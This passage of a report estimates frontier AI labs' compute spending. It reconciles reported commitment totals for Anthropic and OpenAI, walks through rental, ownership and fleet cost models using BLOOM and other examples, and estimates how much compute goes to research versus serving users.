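Reuters wrote that Anthropic expected to spend "at least" $518 billion, a total that can be rebuilt from its parts. Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion) and Broadcom ($161.2 billion) account for $413.7 billion, the roughly 80% that Reuters called non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The rest is as much as $84.5 billion for SpaceX's AI unit and about $20 billion for AMD. The $518 billion can't be a minimum because the SpaceX amount is optional.

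The *Wall Street Journal* saw a later draft, and outlets that relayed its story disagreed about what the $450 billion covered. Business Standard's *Anthropic may spend $750 billion on computing costs as IPO plans advance* (2026) treated it as the total of Anthropic's agreements, most of them non-cancellable. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* treated it as the non-cancellable part of a total above $600 billion. Asianet Newsable's version must be closer, because the individual contracts it lists add up to about $500 billion without SpaceX and AMD. Adding its $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda to Reuters' $518 billion gives $604 billion, and another $150 billion under negotiation brings the total to about the $750 billion in Business Standard's headline.

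Anthropic left the total blank in its October filing, so reporters added up the contracts themselves. Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts, 70% of it non-cancellable. The seven amounts stated in the table of contracts add up to $637 billion, which suggests that he used the same ones. Adding AMD's $20 billion and the $125 billion to $150 billion for future TPUs gives $782 billion to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) attributed the upper figure to MarketWatch, while The Indian Express (2026) attributed it to the *New York Times*. The Indian Express noted that some of these agreements were conditional, so Anthropic might never spend the full amount.

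Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported a lower figure from the same filing. The $567 billion is the sum of $417 billion in agreements and the top of the TPU estimate. UA.News dated the $417 billion to the end of 2025, which is hard to believe because Anthropic's minimum commitments were then only about $55 billion, excluding leases, and the Google, Amazon and SpaceX deals in the table all began in 2026.

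The totals of $807 billion and $895.4 billion are not directly comparable, because the second, from November, leaves out future TPUs and other arrangements without a fixed price. The National Law Review put these at $150 billion to $175 billion, which would bring the comparable total to as much as $1.07 trillion. Google's minimum had risen to $121.3 billion by November, so the seven named contracts came to about $644 billion. Roughly $250 billion of the $895.4 billion must therefore come from deals that the October tallies missed. One may be a $50 billion deal with Fluidstack, a data-centre company, which appears in Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* but not in the Tom's Hardware list.

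Muppidi and Huang also wrote that Anthropic largely couldn't back out of the $895.4 billion. That is true of about three quarters of it. The other $213.8 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, according to Infobae.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that the 10 November amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion and the amount due within 12 months to $70.7 billion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) warned against comparing this total directly with Reuters' figure, because the new total runs to 2045 and Reuters' covered a decade. The amount due within a year rose by about 1% between the two November amendments, so an annual budget estimate hardly changes.

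### What the sellers' accounts add

Outsiders can also look at a contract from the seller's side. Listed companies report remaining performance obligations, the revenue they expect from signed contracts for work they haven't yet done. These figures are most useful when the lab publishes nothing, as with OpenAI.

In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft reported $625 billion of commercial obligations, about 45% of which, or roughly $281 billion, came from OpenAI. Microsoft expected to record about 25% of the $625 billion as revenue within 12 months. Applying that percentage to OpenAI's part would give $70 billion, but in February OpenAI planned to spend only about $55 billion on everything in 2026. OpenAI's payments must therefore come later than those of Microsoft's average customer, so an estimator can't apply Microsoft's overall schedule to OpenAI.

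Other sellers reveal less:

- Oracle reported $523 billion of obligations at the end of November 2025 without stating OpenAI's part. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported a $300 billion contract with OpenAI over about five years, which would be 57% of the total if all of it counted.
- CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had a backlog of $55.6 billion in September 2025 and had announced OpenAI contracts worth up to $22.4 billion. Its backlog is broader than its remaining performance obligations, because it adds other revenue that CoreWeave expects from committed contracts.
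- Amazon announced a $38 billion, seven-year contract with OpenAI in November 2025, or $5.4 billion a year on the straight-line method. Its reported backlog combines all its cloud customers.

Capefearadvisors found that Google and Amazon, Anthropic's largest suppliers, include their Anthropic deals in their filings only within larger totals. SpaceX's prospectus lists its smaller Anthropic deal by name, at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion over three years. That figure was good for the original deal but is now far too low, because Anthropic signed further agreements with SpaceX up to October.

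Even with full disclosure, buyers' and sellers' figures wouldn't match. If a customer can leave on 90 days' notice without a substantial penalty, the seller generally counts only the period before the customer can leave, but Anthropic's total includes some amounts it can cancel. Sellers also leave out most lease income, which accounting rules treat separately, and any use above a contract's minimum.

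### OpenAI's $1.4 trillion

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had committed to about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, at a total cost of about $1.4 trillion. In November he wrote on X that the commitments covered the next eight years. OpenAI published no list of contracts adding up to $1.4 trillion.

OpenAI's cloud contracts with known prices total about $610 billion, less than half of the $1.4 trillion. They consist of $300 billion with Oracle, a $250 billion commitment to Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon and $22.4 billion with CoreWeave. OpenAI's agreements with the chip companies Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD were stated in gigawatts, totalling 26, and some were at an early stage. They may also overlap with the cloud contracts, because Oracle can fill the data centres it rents to OpenAI with Nvidia's chips. The $1.4 trillion is therefore better treated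 as an estimate of what OpenAI's plans would cost than as a purchase commitment like those in Anthropic's filing.

Four months later, OpenAI gave investors a target of around $600 billion by 2030. This covers a shorter period than the earlier figure, which is more than twice as large but runs for eight years from late 2025, to 2033. Both could be true if OpenAI planned to spend the other $800 billion after 2030, at about $267 billion a year. That would be a steep rise, though contracts that deliver capacity in stages put most of the cost in the later years. OpenAI may also have dropped some plans, and without a list of contracts, outsiders can't tell how much of the difference that explains.

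The straight-line method works badly here too. Dividing $1.4 trillion evenly over eight years gives $175 billion a year, more than twice the roughly $80 billion that OpenAI's December figures imply for its total spending in 2026.

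## Modelling compute cost from chips, running time and prices

An outsider without a contract or a leaked budget can still estimate a compute bill from the hardware. One model estimates the cost of a single training run from how long the chips ran, and another estimates the cost of using all of a lab's chips for a year.

### Pricing a training run at rental rates

Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, which engineers call floating-point operations, or FLOP. A chip's data sheet gives its peak speed in operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they average only a fraction of that speed, and this fraction is the utilisation. The running time is:

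chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600 seconds per hour)

The simplest way to turn chip-hours into money is to price them as if the lab had rented every chip:

cost in $ = chip-hours × rental price in $ per chip-hour

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, combines these two formulas to convert operations into dollars. The standard reference for the method is *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Epoch and Stanford. The paper built on rental-price estimates that Epoch had supplied for Stanford's 2024 AI Index.

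BLOOM, a language model that the BigScience research project released in 2022, is a useful example because the developers published their running time and some of their costs. They used 1,161,261 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. Each chip averaged 150 trillion operations per second out of a possible 312 trillion, a utilisation of 48%. That implies about 6.27 × 10²³ operations, and the first formula gives:

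6.27 × 10²³ ÷ (3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.48 × 3,600) = 1.16 million chip-hours

This calculation is only an illustration, because its operation count comes from the reported hours. When a developer doesn't disclose the hours, analysts often estimate the operations as 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the pieces of text the model trains on.

Cottier and colleagues put the rental cost of BLOOM's final training run at $1.99 million, or about $1.71 per chip-hour.

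Analysts can also estimate compute cost without counting operations, by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the price per chip-hour. Epoch AI did this for one OpenAI model, assuming 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The three low values give $130 million, and the three high values give $1.19 billion. Epoch's low and high values are 10th and 90th percentiles, so all three are unlikely to be that low, or that high, at once.

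### Pricing a run on hardware the lab owns

A lab that owns its chips pays no rent, but the chips lose value while it uses them. The second method of Cottier and colleagues charges the run for that loss and adds the electricity. It starts with the price of one chip and its share of the server and network:

acquisition cost per chip = chip price × server factor × network factor

15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 = $30,627

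The chip loses value before the run starts, because newer chips offer more computing for the same money. Cottier and colleagues set the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which means that a chip keeps about 72% of its value from one year to the next. BLOOM's training began in March 2022, about 1.58 years after A100s reached buyers:

value at the start = acquisition cost ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

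30,627 ÷ 10^(0.14 × 1.58) = $18,400

The run then bears the loss in value for the hours it uses. There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.322 is the yearly rate of loss (0.14 × ln 10):

hardware cost = value at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.322

18,400 × 1,161,261 ÷ 8,760 × 0.322 = $786,000

This last formula assumes that the chip loses value linearly, which slightly overstates the loss for long runs. Over a full year, it gives a loss of 32% of the chip's value, compared with 28% on the exact curve.

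Electricity is a small addition. An A100 server can draw 0.8125 kilowatts per chip. The calculation assumes that it averages 75% of that, that cooling and power distribution add 25%, and that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour:

energy cost = chip-hours × server kilowatts per chip × average load × data-centre overhead × $ per kilowatt-hour

1,161,261 × 0.8125 × 0.75 × 1.25 × 0.08 = $71,000

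The total is about $0.86 million. Cottier and colleagues give $0.8 million in one place and $900,000 in another, so the reconstruction matches theirs.

The whole BLOOM project had a grant of about €3 million, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests that the run cost $1.2 million. Compared with that figure, the rental estimate is 66% too high and the ownership estimate is 28% too low.

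Both estimates are too low for OPT-175B, a Meta model. Meta's training log gives a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues estimated $1.5 million by the rental method and $0.7 million by the ownership method. They recommend the ownership method wherever the data allow it, but it was more accurate for only one of the two models. Both runs were also tiny compared with those of today's frontier labs, so they are weak evidence of the discounts a lab gets when it rents 100,000 chips.

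### How far the answer moves

The table changes one input at a time in the BLOOM calculation.

| Change | Method | Before, $m | After, $m | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation falls from 48% to 30% | Rental | 1.99 | 3.18 | +60% |
| Hourly price rises from $1.71 to $2.36 | Rental | 1.99 | 2.74 | +38% |
| Hardware life rises from four years to six | Ownership, straight-line | 1.09 | 0.75 | −31% |
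| Yearly loss of value falls from 28% to 21% | Ownership, Cottier's rule | 0.86 | 0.72 | −16% |
| Yearly loss of value rises from 28% to 34% | Ownership, Cottier's rule | 0.86 | 0.94 | +10% |

Utilisation changes the ownership estimate by the same 60%, because it affects the number of chip-hours. It matters only when an analyst has to calculate chip-hours from the number of operations. BLOOM's developers published their chip-hours, but most frontier labs don't publish theirs.

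The straight-line row spreads the purchase price evenly over the hardware's life, as with Larch's servers. Cottier's rule is less sensitive because, when chips lose value faster, the run uses up a larger part of each chip's value, but the chip is also worth less when the run begins.

Analysts disagree about how long chips last. Until late 2025, financial analysts criticised cloud companies for spreading the cost of chips over six years, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Then the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, the 38% rise that the table applies to BLOOM. SemiAnalysis argued that higher rents extend a chip's useful life. The firm also helps labs find chips to rent, so it isn't disinterested. But the price rise does count against a rule under which chips lose 28% of their value every year, because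 owners whose chips became more valuable to rent probably lost less than that.

### What labs pay for an hour

Advertised prices vary much more than the prices in the table. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s offered at between $1.38 and $12.29 an hour. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train and cost $490 million, or about $1.99 an hour. The same run would cost $340 million at the lowest advertised price and $3 billion at the highest.

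The top of that range doesn't apply to labs, because nobody rents chips on this scale by the hour at list price. Labs mostly sign four- or five-year contracts, according to SemiAnalysis, and negotiate the price privately. Cottier and colleagues therefore used the advertised price for a three-year commitment, which was closest to the quotes they got from cloud companies.

Even a realistic rental price usually overstates costs for a lab that owns its chips. Rent has to cover the cloud company's profit, its interest payments and the time its chips stand idle. On average, Cottier and colleagues' rental estimates were about twice their ownership estimates. The gap may be wider at Google, which has its own TPUs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Google's latest TPU costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a comparable Nvidia chip. Google also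 doesn't pay a cloud company's margin on it. Epoch concluded that Google may pay under $1 for the equivalent of an hour of computing on an H100.

In a shortage, however, an old rental price can be far too low. Epoch AI reported that Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. If these are Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, as Epoch presumes, they equal about 280,000 H100s:

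920 million ÷ (280,000 × 730 hours per month) = $4.50 per H100-hour

That is more than twice the price behind the Grok 4 estimate. Using 2025 rates for all of a lab's 2026 computing could badly understate the cost of whatever part the lab rented late, although older contracts would have protected the rest from the price increase.

Estimates can also go wrong by pairing one chip's hours with another chip's price, because newer chips do more work per hour. According to a SemiAnalysis survey that Epoch cites, a GB200 chip cost $3.30 an hour in August 2025 and an H100 cost $1.30. But a GB200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so a given amount of computing cost almost the same on either chip. Multiplying H100-hours by the GB200 price would make the estimate about 2.5 times too high.

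### Frontier models and their growing cost

When Cottier and colleagues applied the ownership method to 41 frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most expensive, at $40 million, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. On average, the AI chips made up 44% of the cost, the rest of the server 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%.

The cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on rental prices gave nearly the same rate, 2.5. The growth rate is more reliable than any single cost estimate, because an error that affects every model equally, such as a wrong figure for networking, doesn't change it. Leaving out models trained on TPUs, whose prices the researchers had to infer, raised the estimated rate to about 3.

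If the 2.4 rate continued from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest run would cost about $1.1 billion by January 2027:

40 million × 2.4^3.8 = 1.1 billion

Estimates for single models are highly uncertain. For models trained on Nvidia-type chips, Cottier and colleagues put the true cost between 0.3 and 4 times the estimate, with 90% confidence. GPT-4's final run could therefore have cost between $12 million and $160 million. For TPUs, the range is 0.2 to 5 times the estimate.

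A lab also needs far more money up front than the amortised cost of a training run. The hardware that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, 20 times the amount charged to the run.

### Why final runs miss most research spending

The third approach in Cottier and colleagues covers the whole development of a model, including staff. They applied it to GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra:

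development cost = final-run compute cost × development factor + research staff cost

staff cost = contributors × share of full-time work × yearly pay × years of development

The development factor allows for experiments, failed attempts, testing and fine-tuning. Cottier and colleagues put it between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. The evidence is thin. GPT-3's developers spent at least 14% of their compute on smaller versions of the model, and BLOOM's spent about 63%. OPT-175B's developers put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.

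To estimate staff costs, Cottier and colleagues counted the people listed on each model's paper and assumed that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their time on the model, at $330,000 a year including shares. They used different workloads for Gemini Ultra, whose paper lists 941 people. On these assumptions, research staff made up 29% to 49% of the four models' development costs, hardware 47% to 64% and energy 2% to 6%. Without shares, staff made up 19% to 33%. None of these totals includes training data, data-centre buildings or the interest on loans to buy hardware.

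GPT-4's hardware cost was about $40 million for the final run, including energy, and $90 million for the whole development. But even the third approach covers only work on one released model, so it leaves out the lab's spending on research that leads nowhere or that it uses years later.

OpenAI's recent spending shows how much this method can leave out. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) put OpenAI's research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch expected that GPT-4.5 had cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, which would put it under $500 million. Multiplying that by 4, the highest development factor, still gives less than $2 billion. OpenAI also trained other models, but Epoch found that most of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

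Final-run costs can even fall while a lab's research budget grows. Epoch judged that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found it more effective to do more of the later stages of training on a smaller model. An estimator who tracked only final runs would have concluded that OpenAI's research budget was shrinking in a year when it nearly doubled.

### Pricing the whole fleet

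The fleet model avoids this problem by counting every chip, whatever the lab uses it for. Analysts first convert different chips into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines it by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The yearly cost is then:

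cost in $ = average H100-equivalents × 8,760 hours × price in $ per H100-equivalent-hour

Labs rarely publish the number of chips they use, but power is easier to find out:

chips = power of the computing equipment in watts ÷ (server watts per chip × overhead)

For example, 100 megawatts would run about 69,000 H100s, at 1,275 watts each and an overhead of 1.14 for other equipment.

The fleet formulas leave out utilisation, which is correct for a budget because a lab pays for a rented chip whether it is busy or idle. An estimate of how much training the lab did would need to include utilisation.

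Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the estimates that Epoch released on 9 September 2026 for the five largest US developers. The estimates' ranges come from simulations that repeatedly draw each uncertain input at random.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power use that OpenAI disclosed |
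| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's part |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power use |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's part |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX disclosures and satellite images |

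The ranges are widest for DeepMind and Meta because their parent companies own chips that also serve advertising and other businesses. The figure for Anthropic depends on an estimate that OpenAI, a rival, wrote for its investors, so Epoch gave it a larger margin of error than OpenAI's statement about itself.

OpenAI's 2025 bill shows how to use the dataset. Its fleet grew from about 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million during the year. With steady percentage growth the average is about 900,000, and at $2 an hour the cost is:

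900,000 × 8,760 × 2 = $15.8 billion

Epoch AI gives OpenAI's reported cloud spending for 2025 as $16.3 billion. The estimate's close match to this figure depends on the price assumed. At $1.45 an hour, the middle of the range in the August 2025 survey, the estimate would be only $11.4 billion. Pricing the year-end fleet for the whole year at $2 an hour would give $30.5 billion, almost double the reported figure.

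Epoch also ran the calculation in reverse, estimating the number of chips from spending. For the end of 2025, this gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the estimate from power. For the end of 2024, it gave 506,000, about a third more than the 384,000 estimated from power.

The same arithmetic gives Anthropic a cost of $1.38 per H100-equivalent hour, compared with $2.07 for OpenAI. Epoch's estimates imply that Anthropic had about 564,000 H100-equivalents on average in 2025, and its reported cloud bill was $6.8 billion. Anthropic may have paid less because it relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's own chips. It may also have added most of its capacity late in the year, or OpenAI's memo may have overstated Anthropic's capacity.

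### From data centres to yearly costs

Epoch AI's other dataset, its data-centre hub, starts from the buildings. According to its *Methodology*, researchers count cooling units in satellite images, check permits and company statements, and estimate how much power the computing equipment can draw. They expect an estimate to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

They put the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks and $12 billion on construction and land. Spreading this over four years for the chips and 20 for the buildings, and adding about $0.6 billion a year for electricity, gives in billions of dollars:

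yearly cost per gigawatt = 26 ÷ 4 + 12 ÷ 20 + 0.6 = 7.7

If the chips last six years, the yearly cost falls 28%, to $5.5 billion. A gigawatt of Nvidia chips in OpenAI's 2025 mix is roughly 945,000 H100-equivalents, so the owner pays between $0.67 and $0.93 an hour for each H100-equivalent, before interest, maintenance and staff. That agrees with Epoch's view that Google may pay less than $1, and is well below the $1.30 to $1.60 that renters typically paid in August 2025.

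As of 3 December 2026, the hub covered an estimated 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Cloud companies often keep secret who uses a data centre, which is a larger problem for estimating a lab's budget than the incomplete coverage. An outsider may know a data centre's size and cost quite well but not whether to count it in OpenAI's budget, Anthropic's or neither.

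## Dividing compute between research and serving users

Safety researchers run their experiments on research compute, so an estimate of safety spending depends on how much of a lab's compute bill went to research. Turning Anthropic's 6% into dollars, for example, requires an estimate of how much Anthropic spent on research compute.

Anthropic uses its shared machines wherever they are most productive, according to CNN Chile, so a chip used to serve customers in the afternoon may be used to train a model at night. The lab then has to choose a rule for dividing the chip's cost between the two uses.

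Suppose Larch's customers keep half of its rented machines busy for twelve hours a day and a fifth of them for the other twelve, and its researchers use the rest. Customers then use 35% of the machine-hours. If Larch divides its $50 million rental bill by hours used, research costs $32.5 million. If it instead charges serving for the half of the machines it must keep ready for the busy period, research costs $25 million. The same $2.5 million of safety compute is therefore 7.7% of research compute under the first rule and 10% under the second.

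### OpenAI's compute in 2024

Epoch AI rebuilt this split for OpenAI in 2024. The totals came from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September of that year, as *The Information* and the *New York Times* reported them:

- $3 billion for training compute
- $1.8 billion for inference compute, which means running finished models
- $1 billion for research compute, amortised over "multiple years"

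The last item is only one year's part of a larger cost. Epoch assumed that OpenAI had spread it over two years, which turns the $1 billion charge into $2 billion of computing in 2024. It then added training and research together, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI tells them apart:

research compute = 3 + 2 × 1 = 5

all compute = 5 + 1.8 = 6.8

Research therefore took 74% of roughly $7 billion. The two-year spreading period is a guess. Without spreading, research compute would be $4 billion, or 69% of the total. Spread over three years, it would be $6 billion, or 77%. In its later work on chips, Epoch AI lists $6.8 billion as OpenAI's reported cloud spending for 2024, but that is probably the same calculation rather than a second source.

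The $1.8 billion for serving may be too low, since the September documents had to project the last quarter. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about $3.7 billion, and its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of revenue, was 40%, according to The Decoder. That implies a cost of revenue of $2.2 billion. The 2025 figures lead to the same estimate. Revenue of $13.1 billion and a margin of 33% imply a cost of revenue of $8.8 billion, and The Decoder reported that the cost of running models had quadrupled that year, which would put the 2024 cost at $2.2 billion. If serving cost $2.2 billion, research's share in 2024 falls to 69%.

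All of these figures leave out the computing that Microsoft paid for to run OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. Epoch AI estimated that this computing was no more than about a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Adding a quarter of $6.8 billion, or $1.7 billion, to serving would cut research's share from 74% to 59%.

Epoch had no reported figure for final training runs, so it modelled them. It counted models that OpenAI released or announced up to the end of March 2025, starting about a quarter later than the spending, to allow for the delay between training a model and releasing it. For GPT-4.5 it multiplied chips, days and hourly price, the calculation that gave $130 million to $1.19 billion in the previous section. The geometric middle of each range is about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 an hour:

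63,000 × 122 × 24 × 2.12 = $391 million

For the other models, Epoch AI estimated a range for the number of operations and converted it to dollars. GPT-4o's range is 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 5, while the range for the video generator Sora Turbo spans a factor of 100. Epoch assumed that the o-series, OpenAI's reasoning models, used between 1% and 30% as much compute as the models they were built on.

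All the final runs together cost roughly $500 million, about a tenth of the $5 billion spent on research compute. GPT-4.5 alone accounts for about four-fifths of that $500 million, so the estimate depends heavily on guesses about one cluster in Arizona. Still, only a very large error would change the broader finding that final runs used a small share of research compute. Even with all three inputs at their high values, GPT-4.5 would have used less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

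### MiniMax and Z.ai

Data from one company in one year is weak evidence for a general rule. In January 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026) repeated Epoch's calculation with those figures in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
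|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Evidence for research compute | Press reports | Listing documents | Listing documents |
| Final training runs, share of research compute | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu count both pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, and post-training, which shapes how it responds. They count a base model only once if a company released both it and a version fine-tuned from it. The remaining research compute covers experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data, which is training material that other models generate.

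The Chinese companies' research totals are more certain than OpenAI's, but the figures for their final training runs are still estimates based on assumptions. Denain and Wu assumed that chips ran at 15% to 35% of peak speed in most training. For reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting scores, they give 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Using the appendix's range would make the estimated cost of the same reinforcement learning about three times as high.

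MiniMax's higher share comes largely from its Hailuo video models. Without them, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure understates the share for the other models, because MiniMax's research compute still includes whatever compute it used to develop Hailuo.

The denominators, total research compute, are also uncertain. Z.ai's figure covers only computing it bought from others, so it omits research on the company's own machines. For MiniMax, Denain and Wu's figure covers October 2024 to September 2025, but it is slightly lower than the $142 million Epoch AI gives on another page for just the last nine months of that period. Either the two pages define research compute differently or one of them is wrong. If the extra quarter cost as much as the average of the other three, the full-year total would be about $189 million and the final runs' share about 17%.

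These are shares of spending, the right measure for a budget. Final runs would make up a larger share of computing operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs and after failed jobs.

According to the same listing documents, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on running models for customers. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on running models. Research therefore took 79% of MiniMax's compute spending and 95% of Z.ai's. MiniMax's revenue was only $53 million and Z.ai's was $27 million, so these shares are a poor guide to a lab with hundreds of millions of users.

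### Anthropic's first half of 2026

Anthropic's accounts make it possible to estimate research compute by subtraction, without modelling any chips. Tom's Hardware started with the whole compute bill, removed the cost of revenue, and then removed the most that free access to Claude could have cost. In billions of dollars:

8.95 − 2.38 − 0.64 = 5.93

At least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the compute bill, was left for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. The same subtraction for the first half of 2025 leaves $1.20 billion of $2.33 billion, or 51%. Besides chip rental, the compute bill includes data-centre facilities, equipment leases and energy, Daily Sabah reported.

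The calculation treats all $2.38 billion of cost of revenue as compute. Cost of revenue often also includes items such as payment fees and customer support, and any such items would leave more compute for research. If they made up a tenth of the total, the remainder would be $6.17 billion, or 69%.

The cost of free access is less certain, but an earlier leak suggests that it was below Tom's Hardware's limit. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) gives Anthropic's gross margin with and without users who don't pay. In 2024 the margin was −109% with them and −94% without them, so free users cost 15% of revenue, or about $58 million. Anthropic expected the gap to shrink to three percentage points in 2025 and two by 2028. At 2% to 3% of revenue, free access in the first half of 2026 would have cost $330 million to $490 million, which puts research at 68% to 70% of compute.

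Both corrections raise the research share, so "at least" is right if we accept Anthropic's own allocation, but they don't account for any bias in that allocation. For instance, if Anthropic charges spare capacity to research, the $5.93 billion includes machines it was keeping ready for customers.

Using the research and development line, which also includes researchers' pay, would give a much higher figure. The newsletter OnlyCFO (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1: Finance Takeaways*, calculated that moving half of that line into cost of revenue would cut Anthropic's gross margin for the half-year to about 55.5%. This implies that the whole line was about $9.7 billion, more than Anthropic spent on compute in total.

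### Free users, internal use and synthetic data

Several kinds of work could count as either research or serving users. The table reclassifies one item at a time in Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026. The two one-fifth shares are invented, because Anthropic hasn't published either amount.

| Change | Research compute, $bn | All compute, $bn | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 | 8.95 | 66% |
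| Free access counts as research | 6.57 | 8.95 | 73% |
| A fifth of the remainder is internal use and doesn't count as research | 4.74 | 8.95 | 53% |
| A fifth of the remainder is synthetic data and counts with serving | 4.74 | 8.95 | 53% |
| Sales through cloud partners leave the calculation | 5.93 | 7.81 | 76% |

Few people would call free access research, but an estimator who subtracts only the cost of revenue makes that choice without noticing.

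Internal use is harder to classify as research or serving users. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Some of that code runs experiments and some presumably runs billing pages, but Tom's Hardware's remainder includes the computing for both. Each $1 billion that an estimator moves out of that remainder lowers the research share by 11 percentage points.

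Synthetic data is a different problem because making it means running a model, just as serving a customer does. Denain and Wu classify compute by its purpose, so they count synthetic data as research. An analyst who classifies compute by whether the chips are doing training or inference would count it as serving. That rule would also move some safety research to serving, since testing a model for dangerous abilities mostly involves running it. Dividing by purpose is therefore better for estimating safety's share, although it requires information that only the lab has. If internal use and synthetic data each took a fifth of the remainder and neither counted as research, research would fall to 40% of compute.

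The last row of the table excludes the computing used to serve Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, to allow a closer comparison with OpenAI. Anthropic pays for that computing, whereas OpenAI did not pay for the computing Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models. Epoch AI estimated that including or excluding such computing could change each lab's total compute by 10% to 25%. Sales through cloud partners made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue, and the row assumes they also made up 48% of its cost of revenue. Excluding this computing raises the research share by ten percentage points, although the amount of research stays the same.

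The first-half split may also have gone out of date within three months. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, more than in the previous two quarters combined. About $5 billion of that went to the short-term capacity Anthropic had bought at higher prices. If Anthropic charged all of that capacity to serving, research could have received at most $4.9 billion, or 49%. If it averaged the higher prices over all its machines, research spending would include part of the cost of a shortage that customers caused.

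### OpenAI's projected split

OpenAI's February 2026 projections put the cost of training and running models through 2030 at $665 billion, of which nearly $440 billion, or 66%, was for training, according to The Decoder. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027.

Training's share of OpenAI's 2026 compute spending depends on how the total is estimated. OpenAI expected revenue of $30 billion that year and future gross margins of at least 52%, so serving paying customers should have cost no more than $14.4 billion. Adding that to the $32 billion training budget gives $46.4 billion, of which training is 69%. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, and training is 64% of that total.

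| Lab and period | Research compute, $bn | All compute, $bn | Research share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 74% | Press reports, partly projected |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 7.5–9 | 16.3 | 46–55% | Press reports and a projection |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 32 | 46–50 | 64–69% | Forecast, training only |
| OpenAI, through 2030 | 440 | 665 | 66% | Forecast, training only |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 1.20 | 2.33 | At least 51% | Public filing |
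| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 60% | Press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 5.93 | 8.95 | At least 66% | Public filing |

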